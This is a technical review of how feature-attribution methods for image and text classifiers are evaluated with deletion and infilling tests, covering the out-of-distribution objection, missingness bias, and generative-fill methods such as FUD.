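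### How free choice of settings can decide the winner

A researcher can also optimise the test without changing the attributions. In *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) varied three settings, all common in published work: how many pixels to remove at each step, whether to replace them with blur or one of two kinds of noise, and whether to normalise the scores. They searched the 18 resulting combinations for the settings that most favoured LRP, gradient saliency or SHAP over the other two.

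On handwritten digits, switching from uniform noise to blur moved LRP from last place to first. The table shows LRP's area under the deletion curve, where lower is better.

| Replacement | LRP | Gradient saliency | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 25.19 | 20.23 | 23.94 |
| Blur | 19.31 | 22.96 | 24.87 |

On small chest X-rays, each of the three methods came first under some settings, although SHAP's best result only narrowly beat gradient saliency (19.55 against 19.95). On ImageNet, gradient saliency stayed first under all the settings chosen to favour a particular method, but its lead over SHAP could shrink from 3.79 to 0.45.

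Changes in a single method's score are less informative. Wickstrøm and colleagues could lower LRP's score on the digits from 25.20 to 7.86, but the scores seem to be sums over the removal steps, so removing twice as many pixels per step would roughly halve any attribution's score.

One proposed remedy is to rank the methods under every combination of settings and average the ranks. Zero is the best possible score, and the scores of three methods must average 0.33. Across all four image collections, LRP scored 0.29, SHAP 0.31 and gradient saliency 0.41, with standard deviations of 0.14 to 0.31, so LRP and SHAP are practically tied. Averaging makes it harder to pick a favourable setting, but someone still has to choose which settings to include. If most of them remove inputs in much the same way as one of the methods, that method will benefit.

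### What to report

A paper that compares attribution methods should state the removal operators used by each method and by the test. For images, it should also state the size of the removed regions, since a method can match the test in this too. It should repeat the comparison with several operators, including at least one that none of the methods used, and report each result separately so that readers can see whether a method's lead depends on removing inputs in the same way as the test.

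A random ranking shows whether the test can detect anything. In the image tests of Blücher and colleagues, a random order consistently beat established methods under the harshest replacements, whether the test removed the most or the least relevant regions first. They took this as a sign that those tests were unreliable. Without the random order, the ranking of methods would have looked ordinary.

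Comparing an attribution method's score with that of a ranking found by search shows how much the method could still improve. In Zhou and Shah's beam-search experiment, LIME covered about 90% of the distance from the random ranking's score to the searched ranking's score, occlusion 65% and gradient saliency 30%. Edin and colleagues measured from the worst ranking instead of a random one. On long restaurant and business reviews, they found that the best attribution method reached 0.75 of the available range on one classifier and 0.44 on another.

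These figures are informative only if the search is thorough. Edin and colleagues double the number of rankings kept at each step until two doublings in a row barely change the limits. Even then, the optimum applies only to one removal operator and may partly reflect the model's odd behavior on inputs altered by that operator, so a method that falls short of it is not necessarily less faithful.

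## The out-of-distribution objection

The main criticism of deletion and perturbation tests concerns what a fall in the model's output means. The argument runs as follows:

1. Masked inputs are unlike the inputs in the model's training data.
2. Training does not settle what the model outputs for such inputs.
3. The change in output therefore combines the effect of losing information with the model's reaction to a corrupted input.
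4. A deletion curve shows only the total change, so it cannot separate the two.
5. The score computed from the curve is therefore not a clean measure of faithfulness.

Hase and colleagues credit the most concrete version of this argument to *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018). Machine learning normally assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution, and removing features breaks this assumption. If accuracy then falls, the tester cannot know whether the removed features were informative or whether the model performed badly because the altered images were unlike its training data. Hooker and colleagues propose remove and retrain (ROAR), which removes the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image and trains a new model from scratch on the result. If the new model performs badly, the missing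 pixels probably held information that the rest of the image lacked.

To see how much retraining matters, Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs classified 76.68% of clean images correctly but only 0.5% of the masked ones. A new ResNet-50 trained on masked photographs classified 63.53% of masked images correctly. The masked images therefore still held most of the information needed to classify them, but the original network could use almost none of it. The gap between the two networks does not purely measure how corruption affects the original network, because the new network was also trained to classify from scattered pixels.

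### Unnatural to people or unfamiliar to the model

A photograph covered in grey squares looks wrong to a person, but that does not show how a particular model will respond to it. *Faithfulness Under the Distribution* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines out-of-distribution relative to the model under test. By its definition, a masked input is in-distribution if it lies on or near the range of inputs the model has learned, whether or not it looks natural.

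An input can look strange to people even though the model can handle it. For example, one of the two ResNet50s in Blücher and colleagues' work still classified heavily patched photographs confidently. Adversarial perturbations can also make a model fail on a photograph that looks ordinary to people.

In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) measured how unfamiliar masked texts were to classifiers built on BERT and RoBERTa, two closely related language models. They compared the classifiers' internal representations of texts before and after masking the highest-ranked words. Masking two tokens moved the representations of film-review sentences, which averaged 12 tokens, far from those of ordinary sentences, but made little difference for Wikipedia comments, which averaged 97. On average, though, the BERT classifier's prediction on these comments changed only after about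 70% of the tokens were masked, and by then the comments were unfamiliar too.

The representations would have moved somewhat even if the classifier had handled the gaps perfectly, because each was an average over all positions in the text, including the masked ones. The result supports the claim that masked texts are unlike training texts, but does not show that the classifier responded badly to them.

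Images can also be out of distribution to different degrees, so the objection is weaker at the start of a deletion curve, where the image is nearly whole, than at the end.

A model's output for an unfamiliar input is not necessarily arbitrary. Zhu and colleagues argue that real data occupies a tiny part of the space of possible inputs, and that a model can be responsible only for its behaviour there. But every photograph a model classifies after training is new to it in some respect, and ordinary photographs often show objects partly hidden behind others. Training may therefore teach a model something about missing parts, even if nobody planned it. Experiments are needed to find out whether it taught enough for a particular removal operator.

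### Two effects in one number

The claim that a drop combines two effects can be written as an equation. Let $S$ be the set of removed features and $N$ the set of all features, and let $v(N \setminus S)$ be the value function, the model's expected output when only the remaining features are known. Then

$$f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S}) = \underbrace{\bigl[f(x) - v(N \setminus S)\bigr]}_{\text{lost information}} + \underbrace{\bigl[v(N \setminus S) - f(x_{\setminus S})\bigr]}_{\text{reaction to the masking}}$$

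Suppose a model gives the correct class a probability of 0.90 on the full image and 0.20 on the masked one. If the value function for the remaining features is 0.70, lost information accounts for 0.20 of the drop and the reaction to masking for 0.50. If the value function is 0.25, those figures are 0.65 and 0.05. The tester observes only the 0.90 and the 0.20, which fit both cases.

The equation also shows a weakness in the objection. The value function depends on how one draws values for the missing features, and in particular on whether those values must be consistent with the remaining features. Without that choice, the amount of "lost information" is undefined, so the model alone does not determine how to split the drop. Critics who say that a deletion curve mixes two effects need to specify what a curve with only one of them would look like.

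The model's reaction to masking can also make the drop in its output too small. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, show that the shape of a mask can leak information about the class. If a tester greys out a bird along its outline, for example, a classifier may recognise the bird-shaped hole, so that its output stays high even though every pixel of the bird is gone.

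Extra controls help only partly. Subtracting the curve for a random order would isolate the information the ranking had found only if the model's reaction to missing features depended solely on their number. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) lists two other factors, whether the missing pixels belong to the object or the background and how isolated they are from each other, and notes that it is impossible to change one of the three without changing the others. A random order scatters holes across the image, while following a heatmap that highlights one object makes a single large hole.

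### Hase's reply and a stronger argument

Hase and colleagues think the usual form of the objection is too weak. They argue that, for one fixed model, the tester undoubtedly caused the drop by replacing some features. The model might have given a different output if it had been trained on masked inputs, but then it would have been a different model.

This is correct about the cause of the drop, but it leaves open what the drop measures. In the example above, replacing the features lowered the output by 0.70, but the model may not have relied on those features that heavily in the original image.

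Hase and colleagues base their own argument against out-of-distribution inputs on what readers expect. People who hear that a word was "important" to a prediction expect to learn how the model came to treat that word as evidence during training. They do not expect the score to depend on the random seed, which sets the model's initial weights and the order of its training examples, or on the model prior, meaning tendencies that come from the model's design rather than from the data. Hase and colleagues argue that these factors have a large influence when inputs are masked, because the model had no such inputs to learn from. They call the resulting explanations socially misaligned, meaning that the explanations convey a different kind of information from what people think they convey.

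Their example is a BERT model trained on a sentiment dictionary to classify single words as positive or negative. To score a word, the tester replaces it with the MASK token. Each input is one word, so every masked input is just MASK, and every score depends on the model's output for it. The dictionary does not contain MASK, so the model cannot have learned from its training data whether MASK is positive or negative.

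Suppose two such classifiers differ only in their random seed and agree on every real word:

| Classifier | Probability that "superb" is positive | Probability that MASK is positive | Score for "superb" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Seed 2 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.85 |

The word seems almost irrelevant to one classifier and decisive for the other, although both learned the same thing about it. In this example the seed distorts the size of the scores, but the ranking of the positive words stays the same because the same number is subtracted from each word's probability.

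Longer texts have the same problem once most of their words are removed. Crothers and colleagues masked words in the phrase "The beautiful images and solemn words", which a classifier had rated 99.1% likely to be positive. With "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" masked, the figure fell to 71.7%. Masking more words raised it again, to 94.8% when only "words" was left. Nothing positive remained by then, so the high figure looks like the classifier's default answer for a nearly empty input. A classifier with a negative default would have had a very different deletion curve.

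Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) tested seed dependence in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* by comparing explanations of two models that differed only in their initial weights. According to Crothers and colleagues, the study found that nearly equivalent models could have different explanations, and that models with the same architecture and similar accuracy could get very different faithfulness scores.

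Two equally accurate models may rely on different words, so their explanations can differ without either being wrong. Hase and colleagues accept that the seed also affects a model's behaviour on ordinary inputs, so their objection has to be that the seed matters more on masked inputs, where no training data constrains the model. A good test would therefore check whether models trained with different seeds disagree more about masked texts than about whole ones.

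The argument also depends on the audience. Hase and colleagues have in mind a typical person who has heard the standard description of these explanations. A specialist who knows that a score compares a word with MASK would not be misled in the same way. Most readers of a heatmap are probably closer to the typical person. For them, this argument is better than the original because it shows what is wrong with the score even when nobody disputes the cause of the drop. As a remedy, Hase and colleagues propose including masked inputs in the model's training.

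### A real effect of a stated change

Defenders of the tests can reply that a deletion score is an exact measure of something narrower, the effect of a particular input change on the model's output. "Setting these pixels to black lowers the output by 0.4" is true of the model whatever was in the training data. This information is also useful when the change could happen in practice, such as when dirt covers part of a camera lens or a hospital omits a measurement.

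Crothers and colleagues similarly suggest renaming the property these tests measure in text models "sensitivity to iterative masking". This would remove most of the objection, because researchers would no longer claim to be measuring what the model relied on in the original text.

But people use attributions to find out what the model relied on, and the narrower claim does not establish that. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that deletion and insertion scores do not measure whether the model processes a masked input through the same internal computation as the original. It reports that even black inputs with no content can produce high confidence. If masking causes the model to use a different computation, the change in output is real, but it comes from a process that played no part in the original prediction.

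The defence therefore works only for testers who want to know the effect of the particular change they made, such as blackening pixels to simulate a dirty lens. A tester who blackens pixels to approximate withholding their information from the model still needs to show that the approximation is good.

### Whether a shared bias cancels out

Another defence is that comparisons between attribution methods remain valid even though the scores are biased. All the methods are tested on the same model with the same removal operator, so the bias may affect them equally. If the model's reaction to masking lowered the output by an amount $r(k)$ that depended only on the number $k$ of removed features, every method's deletion score would fall by the same average of $r(k)$, and their order would not change. Crothers and colleagues support a version of this view. They reject using faithfulness scores to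 compare different models but consider them meaningful for comparing explanations of the same model.

The defence fails if the model's reaction also depends on which features are missing. Suppose one attribution picks two neighbouring patches whose contents contribute 0.4 to the output, and another picks two distant patches that contribute 0.3. If one large hole lowers the output by a further 0.1 and two separate holes lower it by a further 0.3, the total drops are 0.5 and 0.6. The second attribution then scores better even though its patches contribute less. The earlier experiments in which changing the baseline changed the order of the methods suggest that such cases are not rare.

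Hooker and colleagues use a small experiment to argue that a completely wrong ranking can score well in a test without retraining. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which held information about the label, and fitted a linear model. They then removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining it stayed level until they began removing the informative features.

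The experiment is weaker evidence against the defence than it looks, because all 16 features contained the same random noise in different strengths, and the model could use the uninformative features to cancel it. In a simpler case, $x_1 = z + \eta$ and $x_2 = \eta$, where $z$ determines the label and $\eta$ is noise. The best model computes $x_1 - x_2$, which equals $z$. Although $x_2$ alone reveals nothing about the label, the model depends on it, and setting it to zero puts the noise back into the output. The "worst" ranking in the experiment was wrong about which features held information on the label, but it may still have been right about which features the fitted model depended on, which is what faithfulness concerns. Stronger evidence against the defence comes from real image classifiers.

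### How large the effect is in image models

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, introduced the name missingness bias for a systematic shift in a model's predictions caused by the masking itself. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure it by comparing how often the model predicts each class before and after masking:

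$$\text{MissingnessBias}(f) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \mathcal{D}'}\,\text{Class}(f(x')) \,\Big\|\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\,\text{Class}(f(x))\Bigr) = \sum_c q_c \log \frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of clean inputs, and $\mathcal{D}'$ is the distribution of masked inputs, in which each feature is missing with a fixed probability. $\text{Class}(f(x))$ is a list with a 1 for the predicted class and a 0 for every other, so its average is the share of predictions in each class. These shares are $p_c$ for clean inputs and $q_c$ for masked ones. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

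If a model classifies 50% of clean scans but 90% of masked scans as healthy, the bias is $0.9\log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\log(0.1/0.5) \approx 0.37$ with natural logarithms. The bias is zero if masking does not change these shares.

A value of zero does not guarantee that masking is harmless. If half the predictions were "healthy" and half were "tumor", masking could flip every one of them and leave the shares unchanged. A high value does not always indicate a fault either, since "healthy" may be a reasonable answer once the tumour is hidden. The measure is most informative when masking leaves the important evidence visible.

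Sridhar and colleagues credit the formula to Jain and colleagues, who instead reported the entropy of the predicted classes, a measure of how evenly the predictions are spread. If the clean predictions are spread evenly over $m$ classes, as they roughly are for ImageNet, the KL divergence is $\log m$ minus the entropy of the masked predictions, so a fall in entropy is the same as a rise in missingness bias.

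Jain and colleagues removed patches from 10,000 ImageNet photographs and compared two networks, a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer. The ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the whole image and cannot skip a patch, so they painted the removed patches black. For the transformer, they dropped the corresponding tokens.

| What they measured | ResNet-50, black patches | Vision transformer, dropped tokens |
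|---|---|---|
| Spread of predictions after removing half the image | Skewed towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton | Stayed roughly even |
| Individual predictions | Changed quickly, even with the least salient patches removed first | Mostly unchanged even with large parts missing |
| Changed predictions | Largely unrelated to the image once a quarter was missing | Still related to the original class |

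In one example, the ResNet labelled a photograph of a flatworm "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were blacked out. A grid of black squares looks like a crossword, so the network was apparently classifying the mask. The transformer labelled the photograph "flatworm" or "sea slug".

The main comparison changes both the network and the removal operator, so it cannot show which one made the difference. In a further experiment that also used black patches with the transformer, the transformer still showed much less bias than the ResNet, but more than it did with dropped tokens, so both the architecture and the operator mattered. Other fixed colours caused much the same problem for the ResNet as black. Blur reduced the bias without eliminating it, but it also removes less information.

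Jain and colleagues then tested whether comparisons between explanations remain valid when the same bias affects all of them. For each network, they removed the patches ranked highest in each of four explanations and recorded how often the prediction changed. The four were a LIME explanation of the network itself, one from a copy trained with a different seed, one from the other kind of network, and a random one.

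On the ResNet, all four explanations changed predictions at about the same rate. The bias may have been the same for every explanation, but it was so large that the test could not distinguish LIME from chance. On the transformer, the network's own explanation changed the most predictions and its copy's changed the second most, while the random explanation and the ResNet's changed few. The test could also distinguish the explanations on a ResNet trained on images with half the patches missing.

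This is good evidence against the shared-bias defence for convolutional networks with black patches. However, LIME also painted patches black to compute its scores for the ResNet, so the bias may have distorted the explanation as well as the test. The ResNet's LIME scores were unstable. When Jain and colleagues repeated LIME with eight fill colours, the top-ranked patches agreed across colours only slightly more than random choices would have.

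Some later researchers treat dropping tokens as a complete solution. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, argue that dropping a token keeps the input within the range a transformer can handle, so the change in output reflects only the lost information. This is more plausible for their own method, which drops one token out of 196, than for a deletion curve, which drops nearly all of them. Jain and colleagues showed only that the transformer reacted less to missing patches, not that it didn't react at all.

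Built-in support for missing features can even increase missingness bias. Sridhar and colleagues found this on two tabular medical datasets with XGBoost, a decision-tree method that accepts missing values directly.

Vision transformers are also vulnerable if the tester blackens pixels instead of dropping tokens. Sridhar and colleagues fine-tuned one to detect tumours in brain scans. For one scan, it correctly predicted "tumor" from the complete image and from only some of the relevant regions. When the researchers blackened irrelevant regions and left the tumour visible, the prediction changed to "healthy". Across the dataset, this masking also shifted predictions towards "healthy", even when the researchers spared the central patches, where tumours were most likely to be.

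"Irrelevant" here is defined by where the tumour is, but a network might reasonably use distant parts of the scan, for example by comparing the two halves of the brain. Still, lost evidence alone is hard to accept as the explanation for a consistent shift towards one class. An attribution computed from these outputs could give a blank corner of the scan a high score for "tumor" just because blackening it shifts the network's output towards "healthy".

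### How large the effect is in text models

The choice of removal method also matters for text, although words are easier to remove than pixels. Hase and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers with ten random seeds each on the sentence pairs in SNLI and the film-review sentences in SST-2. They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens in five ways and measured how far accuracy fell. Each method removed the same tokens, so any difference in accuracy came from the method.

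| Method | What happens to a removed token | Accuracy on masked texts |
|---|---|---|
| Attention mask | The other tokens cannot attend to it | Among the best two |
| MASK token | The MASK token takes its place | Among the best two |
| Slice out | It disappears and the text gets shorter | Up to 4.72 points below attention masking (RoBERTa, SST-2) |
| Zero vector | Zeros replace its internal representation | Up to 10.45 points below the MASK token (BERT, SST-2) |
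| Marginalize | The model's outputs are averaged over likely replacement words | Often more than 10 points below the best method |

The method that produces the most natural text had the lowest accuracy, which is surprising if accuracy measures how familiar the text is. A likely reason is that fluent replacements can change the meaning. Filling the blank in "a ____ film" with either "great" or "dull" makes an ordinary sentence, but one of them doesn't match the label. Hase and colleagues use accuracy only as a proxy for how far the texts are from the training distribution, and the proxy is limited because accuracy can also be low when a text is normal but its meaning has changed.

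The proxy is more convincing for the other four methods, which add no new words. When the researchers trained BERT classifiers on masked SNLI texts, accuracy on those texts rose by up to 22.9 points and the differences between the methods almost vanished. This suggests the differences came mainly from unfamiliarity, since the methods removed the same information before and after the extra training.

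Models also react to masking strongly enough to mislead comparisons between them. Crothers and colleagues masked words in the order given by integrated gradients until a classifier's prediction changed. Their fidelity score is 100% minus the average share of tokens they had to mask. A text whose prediction never changes counts as fully masked and so adds nothing to the score.

| Dataset | Classifier | F1 score (accuracy measure) | Fidelity | Texts whose prediction never changed |
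|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | BERT | 91.0 | 49.1 | 35% |
| Film reviews | RoBERTa | 92.0 | 45.5 | 35.5% |
| Wikipedia comments, toxic or not | BERT | 90.3 | 30.4 | 9% |
| Wikipedia comments, toxic or not | RoBERTa | 90.7 | 11.8 | 86% |

On the Wikipedia comments, the two classifiers were almost equally accurate, but BERT's fidelity score was more than twice RoBERTa's. About 91% of the comments were not toxic, and removing words from a harmless comment rarely makes it toxic. RoBERTa's unchanged predictions were therefore mostly sensible, while many of BERT's changes were probably mistakes. BERT scored higher even though it handled the masked comments worse. Crothers and colleagues note that earlier researchers had used similar scores to suggest that RoBERTa might be less interpretable than BERT.

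A changed prediction can mislead even when the altered text reads naturally. Masking the word "vote" in a headline about a recall vote in Venezuela changed a BERT classifier's prediction from "world news" to "business news". Replacing "vote" with "election" caused the same change, although the headline kept its meaning. A deletion test would count the first change as a success for an attribution that ranked "vote" highest. The second change suggests that the classifier was sensitive to the exact word, not only to losing the information that the story was about a vote.

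## Filling removed regions with generated content

Infilling replaces removed features with plausible content from a generative model, so the masked input looks like an ordinary photograph or sentence. If a tester removes a dog from a photograph of a lawn, the generator might fill the gap with grass. Many fillings are usually plausible, so the tester ideally draws several and averages the tested model's output over them.

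Let $x_K$ be the features the tester keeps and $z$ the content that fills the gap. The averaged output is

$$v(K) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z \mid x_K)}\bigl[f(x_K, z)\bigr] \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} f(x_K, z_j), \qquad z_j \sim p_G(z \mid x_K)$$

The true distribution $p$ of what could be in the removed region is unknown, so tests use a generator $p_G$ instead. If the model outputs 0.9 on the original image and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 on three filled versions, the average filled output is 0.4 and the drop is 0.5. This is conditional removal, since the fillings depend on the features that remain. Many tests use only one filling per input to save time.

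### Early work on images

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) used infilling to compute attributions in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*. Their method, FIDO, searches for the smallest part of an image that keeps the classifier confident when a generator fills in the rest. CA-GAN, a network trained to complete photographs with missing regions, worked best as the generator. When Chang and colleagues removed random pixels from 1,000 images, a ResNet assigned the correct class a much higher probability if the gaps were filled with generated content than if they were filled with the mean colour, blur or noise.

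Chang and colleagues then tested the attributions on 1,533 images by replacing the highest-scoring pixels with content from CA-GAN. FIDO with CA-GAN needed the fewest replacements to lower the class score by a given amount. They conceded that using the same generator for the attributions and the test might have helped it, but pointed out that FIDO also beat the fixed fills when it used a different generator or the average of nearby pixels. Those fills also depend on the surrounding pixels, though, so they still resemble the content used in the test more than a fixed colour does.

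Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) provide better evidence in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*. They put a generator inside three existing methods: occlusion with a sliding patch, LIME, and a simplified version of Meaningful Perturbation, which looks for a small region where blurring removes the class. The table shows deletion scores, where lower is better. Random maps scored 0.208 on ImageNet and 0.215 on Places365, a dataset of scenes.

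| Method | ImageNet, usual fill | ImageNet, generated fill | Places365, usual fill | Places365, generated fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch | 0.200 | 0.177 | 0.256 | 0.194 |
| LIME | 0.136 | 0.117 | 0.192 | 0.158 |
| Meaningful Perturbation, simplified | 0.153 | 0.131 | 0.198 | 0.187 |

The test removed pixels by setting them to zero, as the usual sliding patch and LIME do, yet the versions with generated fills scored better. One reason may be that the classifier labelled about 20.5% of LIME's grey-patched images as jigsaw puzzle, maze or hen-of-the-wood (a mushroom). With generated fills, the labels were spread almost evenly over the classes.

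Agarwal and Nguyen also cut the bird out of 1,000 photographs and filled the hole in four ways. A classifier that had recognised 92.3% of the birds still named the right species in 26.4% of the images filled with blur, 13.3% of those filled with grey, 8.9% of those filled by inpainting and 4.4% of those filled with noise. Some of the drop with noise may come from corruption of the image rather than the loss of the bird.

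Infilling worked badly in the opposite direction, when the researchers kept the bird and generated a new background. The generator added feathers and beaks to the scene because it had learned to fill in missing parts of a photograph from what surrounds them, rather than to create a background for an isolated object. This matters for insertion tests, which start with most of the image missing.

### Input marginalisation for text

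Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, applied the same idea to single words, in the method that Ju and colleagues call Marg. The average runs over every word $w$ in BERT's vocabulary $V$, weighted by the probability that BERT gives it at position $i$:

$$p(y \mid x_{-i}) = \sum_{w \in V} p(w \mid x_{-i})\; p(y \mid x_{-i}, w)$$

The word's score is how much the log-odds of the predicted class, $\log_2 \frac{p}{1-p}$, fall from the original text to this average. The vocabulary has 30,522 entries, so Kim and colleagues skip words with a probability below 0.00001. That leaves 791 candidates on average and barely changes the scores.

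In "It's also, clearly, great fun", replacing the second comma with a padding token lowered the probability of "positive" from 0.979 to 0.890, which made the comma appear important. Replacing it with "a" gave 0.977, and replacing it with "not" gave 0.457. But BERT gave "not" a probability of only 0.002 in that position, so it hardly affected the average. Across 500 explanations, words that people had labelled neutral scored 0.053 on average with this method and 0.175 with zero replacement.

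Kim and colleagues also ran a deletion test in which BERT supplied replacements for up to 20% of the words. Input marginalisation scored 0.497, against 0.528 for zero replacement and 0.517 for an "unknown word" token (lower is better). They did not compare it with deleting the word without replacing it.

Pham, Bui and colleagues added that comparison in *Double Trouble* (2021), using datasets of film reviews (SST-2), sentence pairs (e-SNLI) and reading-comprehension questions (MultiRC). The table shows areas under the deletion curve, where lower is better.

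| Dataset | How the test removes words | Input marginalisation | Leave-one-out by deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Deletes them | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| Film reviews | Replaces them using BERT | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| Sentence pairs | Deletes them | 0.391 | 0.251 |
| Sentence pairs | Replaces them using BERT | 0.282 | 0.333 |

Each method scored better when the test removed words the way that method does. Pham and colleagues therefore used four other measures, though not every measure on every dataset. Two were versions of remove and retrain (ROAR), one deleting words and the other replacing them with BERT's suggestions. On film reviews, the two methods differed significantly in only one of six comparisons, which favoured leave-one-out. On all three datasets, leave-one-out also agreed better overall with the words people had highlighted. In the final test, which randomised the classifier's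 last layer, leave-one-out's scores changed more, which is the better result.

Part of the explanation is that deleting one word lowered the classifiers' accuracy by only 1.1 to 4.9 points, which left little for realistic replacements to repair. LIME deletes about half the words at a time, which lowered accuracy by 16 to 26 points. When BERT filled LIME's gaps, LIME did better on every ROAR variant. With the top 30% of words deleted, for example, a retrained classifier's accuracy was 70.8% for LIME with BERT and 77.5% for ordinary LIME, where lower is better. However, agreement with human highlights fell slightly. Infilling seems most useful when masking lowers accuracy the most.

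### When the generator restores the evidence

Generators are good at reconstructing what was removed. If a tester removes a dog's ear from an image, a good generator will probably draw another ear, and the classifier's output will hardly change even if the ear was decisive.

For a single word, the size of this effect follows from the averaging formula. Let $q$ be the generator's probability for the original word and $\bar f$ the average output over all the other candidates. The fall in output is then

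$$f(x) - \bigl[q f(x) + (1-q)\bar f\,\bigr] = (1-q)\bigl(f(x) - \bar f\,\bigr)$$

If BERT gives the original word a probability of $q = 0.81$, the fall in the classifier's probability cannot exceed 0.19, however heavily the classifier relies on the word. Pham and colleagues found that BERT's first guess was the original word 49% of the time on film reviews, 59% on sentence pairs and 65% on reading comprehension. BERT gave these correct guesses an average probability of between 0.81 and 0.86. In "hot air balloons", it gave "hot" a probability of 0.9997, and the word's attribution score stayed near zero even when the researchers randomised the classifier's last layer three times.

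The limit of 0.19 applies to probabilities, but the published scores use log-odds, which magnify changes near 0 and 1. Suppose every other candidate lowers the output from 0.99 to 0. The word's score is then about 4.6 when $q = 0.81$, but only 0.04 when $q = 0.9997$. The objection is therefore very strong for words like "hot" but weaker for a typical correct guess.

A near-zero score for "hot" is reasonable as a measure of how much information the text loses without the word, because the reader can still infer it, but wrong as a measure of whether the classifier uses it. In a deletion test, the same effect would penalise an attribution that correctly ranks "hot" first. Removing "hot", "air" and "balloons" together makes them harder to guess, and Pham and colleagues suggest that infilling may work better on phrases than on single words.

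### A score that depends on two models

Attribution scores also depend on the generator's training data. Kim and colleagues initially found high scores for "film" and "movie" in reviews, although neither word expresses an opinion. After they trained BERT further on film reviews, the score for "film" fell from 0.256 to 0.007 and the score for "movie" from 0.631 to 0.321, even though the classifier was the same. The general-purpose BERT had assigned too low a probability to "film" as the missing word in a film review.

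Filling the gaps with text from real examples requires no generator, but the inserted text also affects the result. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) kept the top-ranked 20% of words and either deleted the rest or replaced them with passages from other examples. They measured how often an attribution's words preserved the prediction better than random words did. For one Llama model on sentence pairs, attention scores beat random words 86.4% of the time with deletion but 42.6% of the time with replacement. For the same model on long film reviews, the rate was higher with replacement (91.8%) than with deletion (71.3%).

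Gaps this large were rare. On the short texts, the median difference for attention scores was 1.7 points. Even so, Basu and Chakraborty conclude that faithfulness depends on the operator and recommend reporting both results. The borrowed passages are real text, but they may not fit the words around them. They can also carry evidence for another label, even after the researchers filter out words that indicate a label.

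### FUD

Zhu and colleagues designed Faithfulness Under the Distribution (FUD) to keep masked images realistic without letting the generator restore evidence for the class. FUD uses a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise in many small steps. For each image and each share of pixels to keep, the procedure is as follows:

1. Keep the highest-ranked pixels and replace all the others with random noise. If the mask $M$ is 1 for kept pixels and 0 elsewhere, and $\epsilon$ is noise, the starting image is $M \odot x + (1-M) \odot \epsilon$.
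2. Use the diffusion model to move the image towards more realistic ones. The model estimates $\nabla \log P(x_t)$, the direction in which the current image $x_t$ becomes more probable fastest.
3. After every step, restore the kept pixels to their exact original values.
4. In the last 5% of the steps, also push the image away from the class $y$ that the classifier originally predicted. The direction becomes

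$$\nabla \log P(x_t) - \nabla \log P(y \mid x_t)$$

The second term discourages the generator from adding new evidence for $y$. It takes effect late in generation because a classifier's gradient is unreliable on a very noisy image. The tester then runs the classifier on the finished image and repeats the process with fewer pixels kept. If confidence stays high, the attribution has kept the pixels that support the prediction, so a higher FUD score is better. FUD is a least-relevant-first deletion test, and it has no counterpart that removes the most relevant pixels first.

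Zhu and colleagues tested 11 attribution methods on 1,000 ImageNet images, using a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. They measured realism by how well a detector could separate masked images from real ones, with 0.5 being chance and 1 being perfect separation. ROAD, included for comparison, fills pixels by interpolation without a generative model.

| Test | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
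| Insertion and deletion | 0.897 | 0.878 |
| Infidelity | 0.780 | 0.818 |
| ROAD | 0.712 | 0.758 |
| FUD | 0.686 | 0.645 |

FUD's images were the hardest to detect on both networks, though the detector still did better than chance. On the ResNet-50, images from the much simpler ROAD were almost as hard to detect. FUD took about four seconds per image with 100 diffusion steps.

Confidence also fell more steadily under FUD. For integrated gradients on the ResNet-50, a measure of steadiness (1 means that confidence never rises as pixels are removed) increased from 0.22 to 0.69. A smoother curve is easier to read, but smoothness doesn't guarantee that the test measures the right thing.

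The masked images were also much more similar to the originals, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 25.2 decibels, compared with 10.5 for insertion and deletion. Zhu and colleagues treat this as a strength, although, as with R-OMS, a replacement that removed nothing would score best. When half or more of the pixels were kept, the filled images looked almost the same as the originals, so the filling may still restore the evidence that was meant to be removed.

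FUD changed the ranking considerably. Iterative search attribution (ISA) had the best insertion score of the 11 methods but came tenth under FUD, while integrated gradients rose from seventh to third. The published comparison has no random ranking, so it doesn't show how far above chance any of these methods is.

### Whether FUD's gradient term creates a bias

The last step of FUD changes the filled pixels in the direction that most lowers the classifier's confidence, the same operation that produces adversarial perturbations. Zhu and colleagues say that testing unimportant features separately would amplify adversarial effects, and give this as one reason for keeping only the important ones. However, this step changes the removed pixels whichever features the tester keeps.

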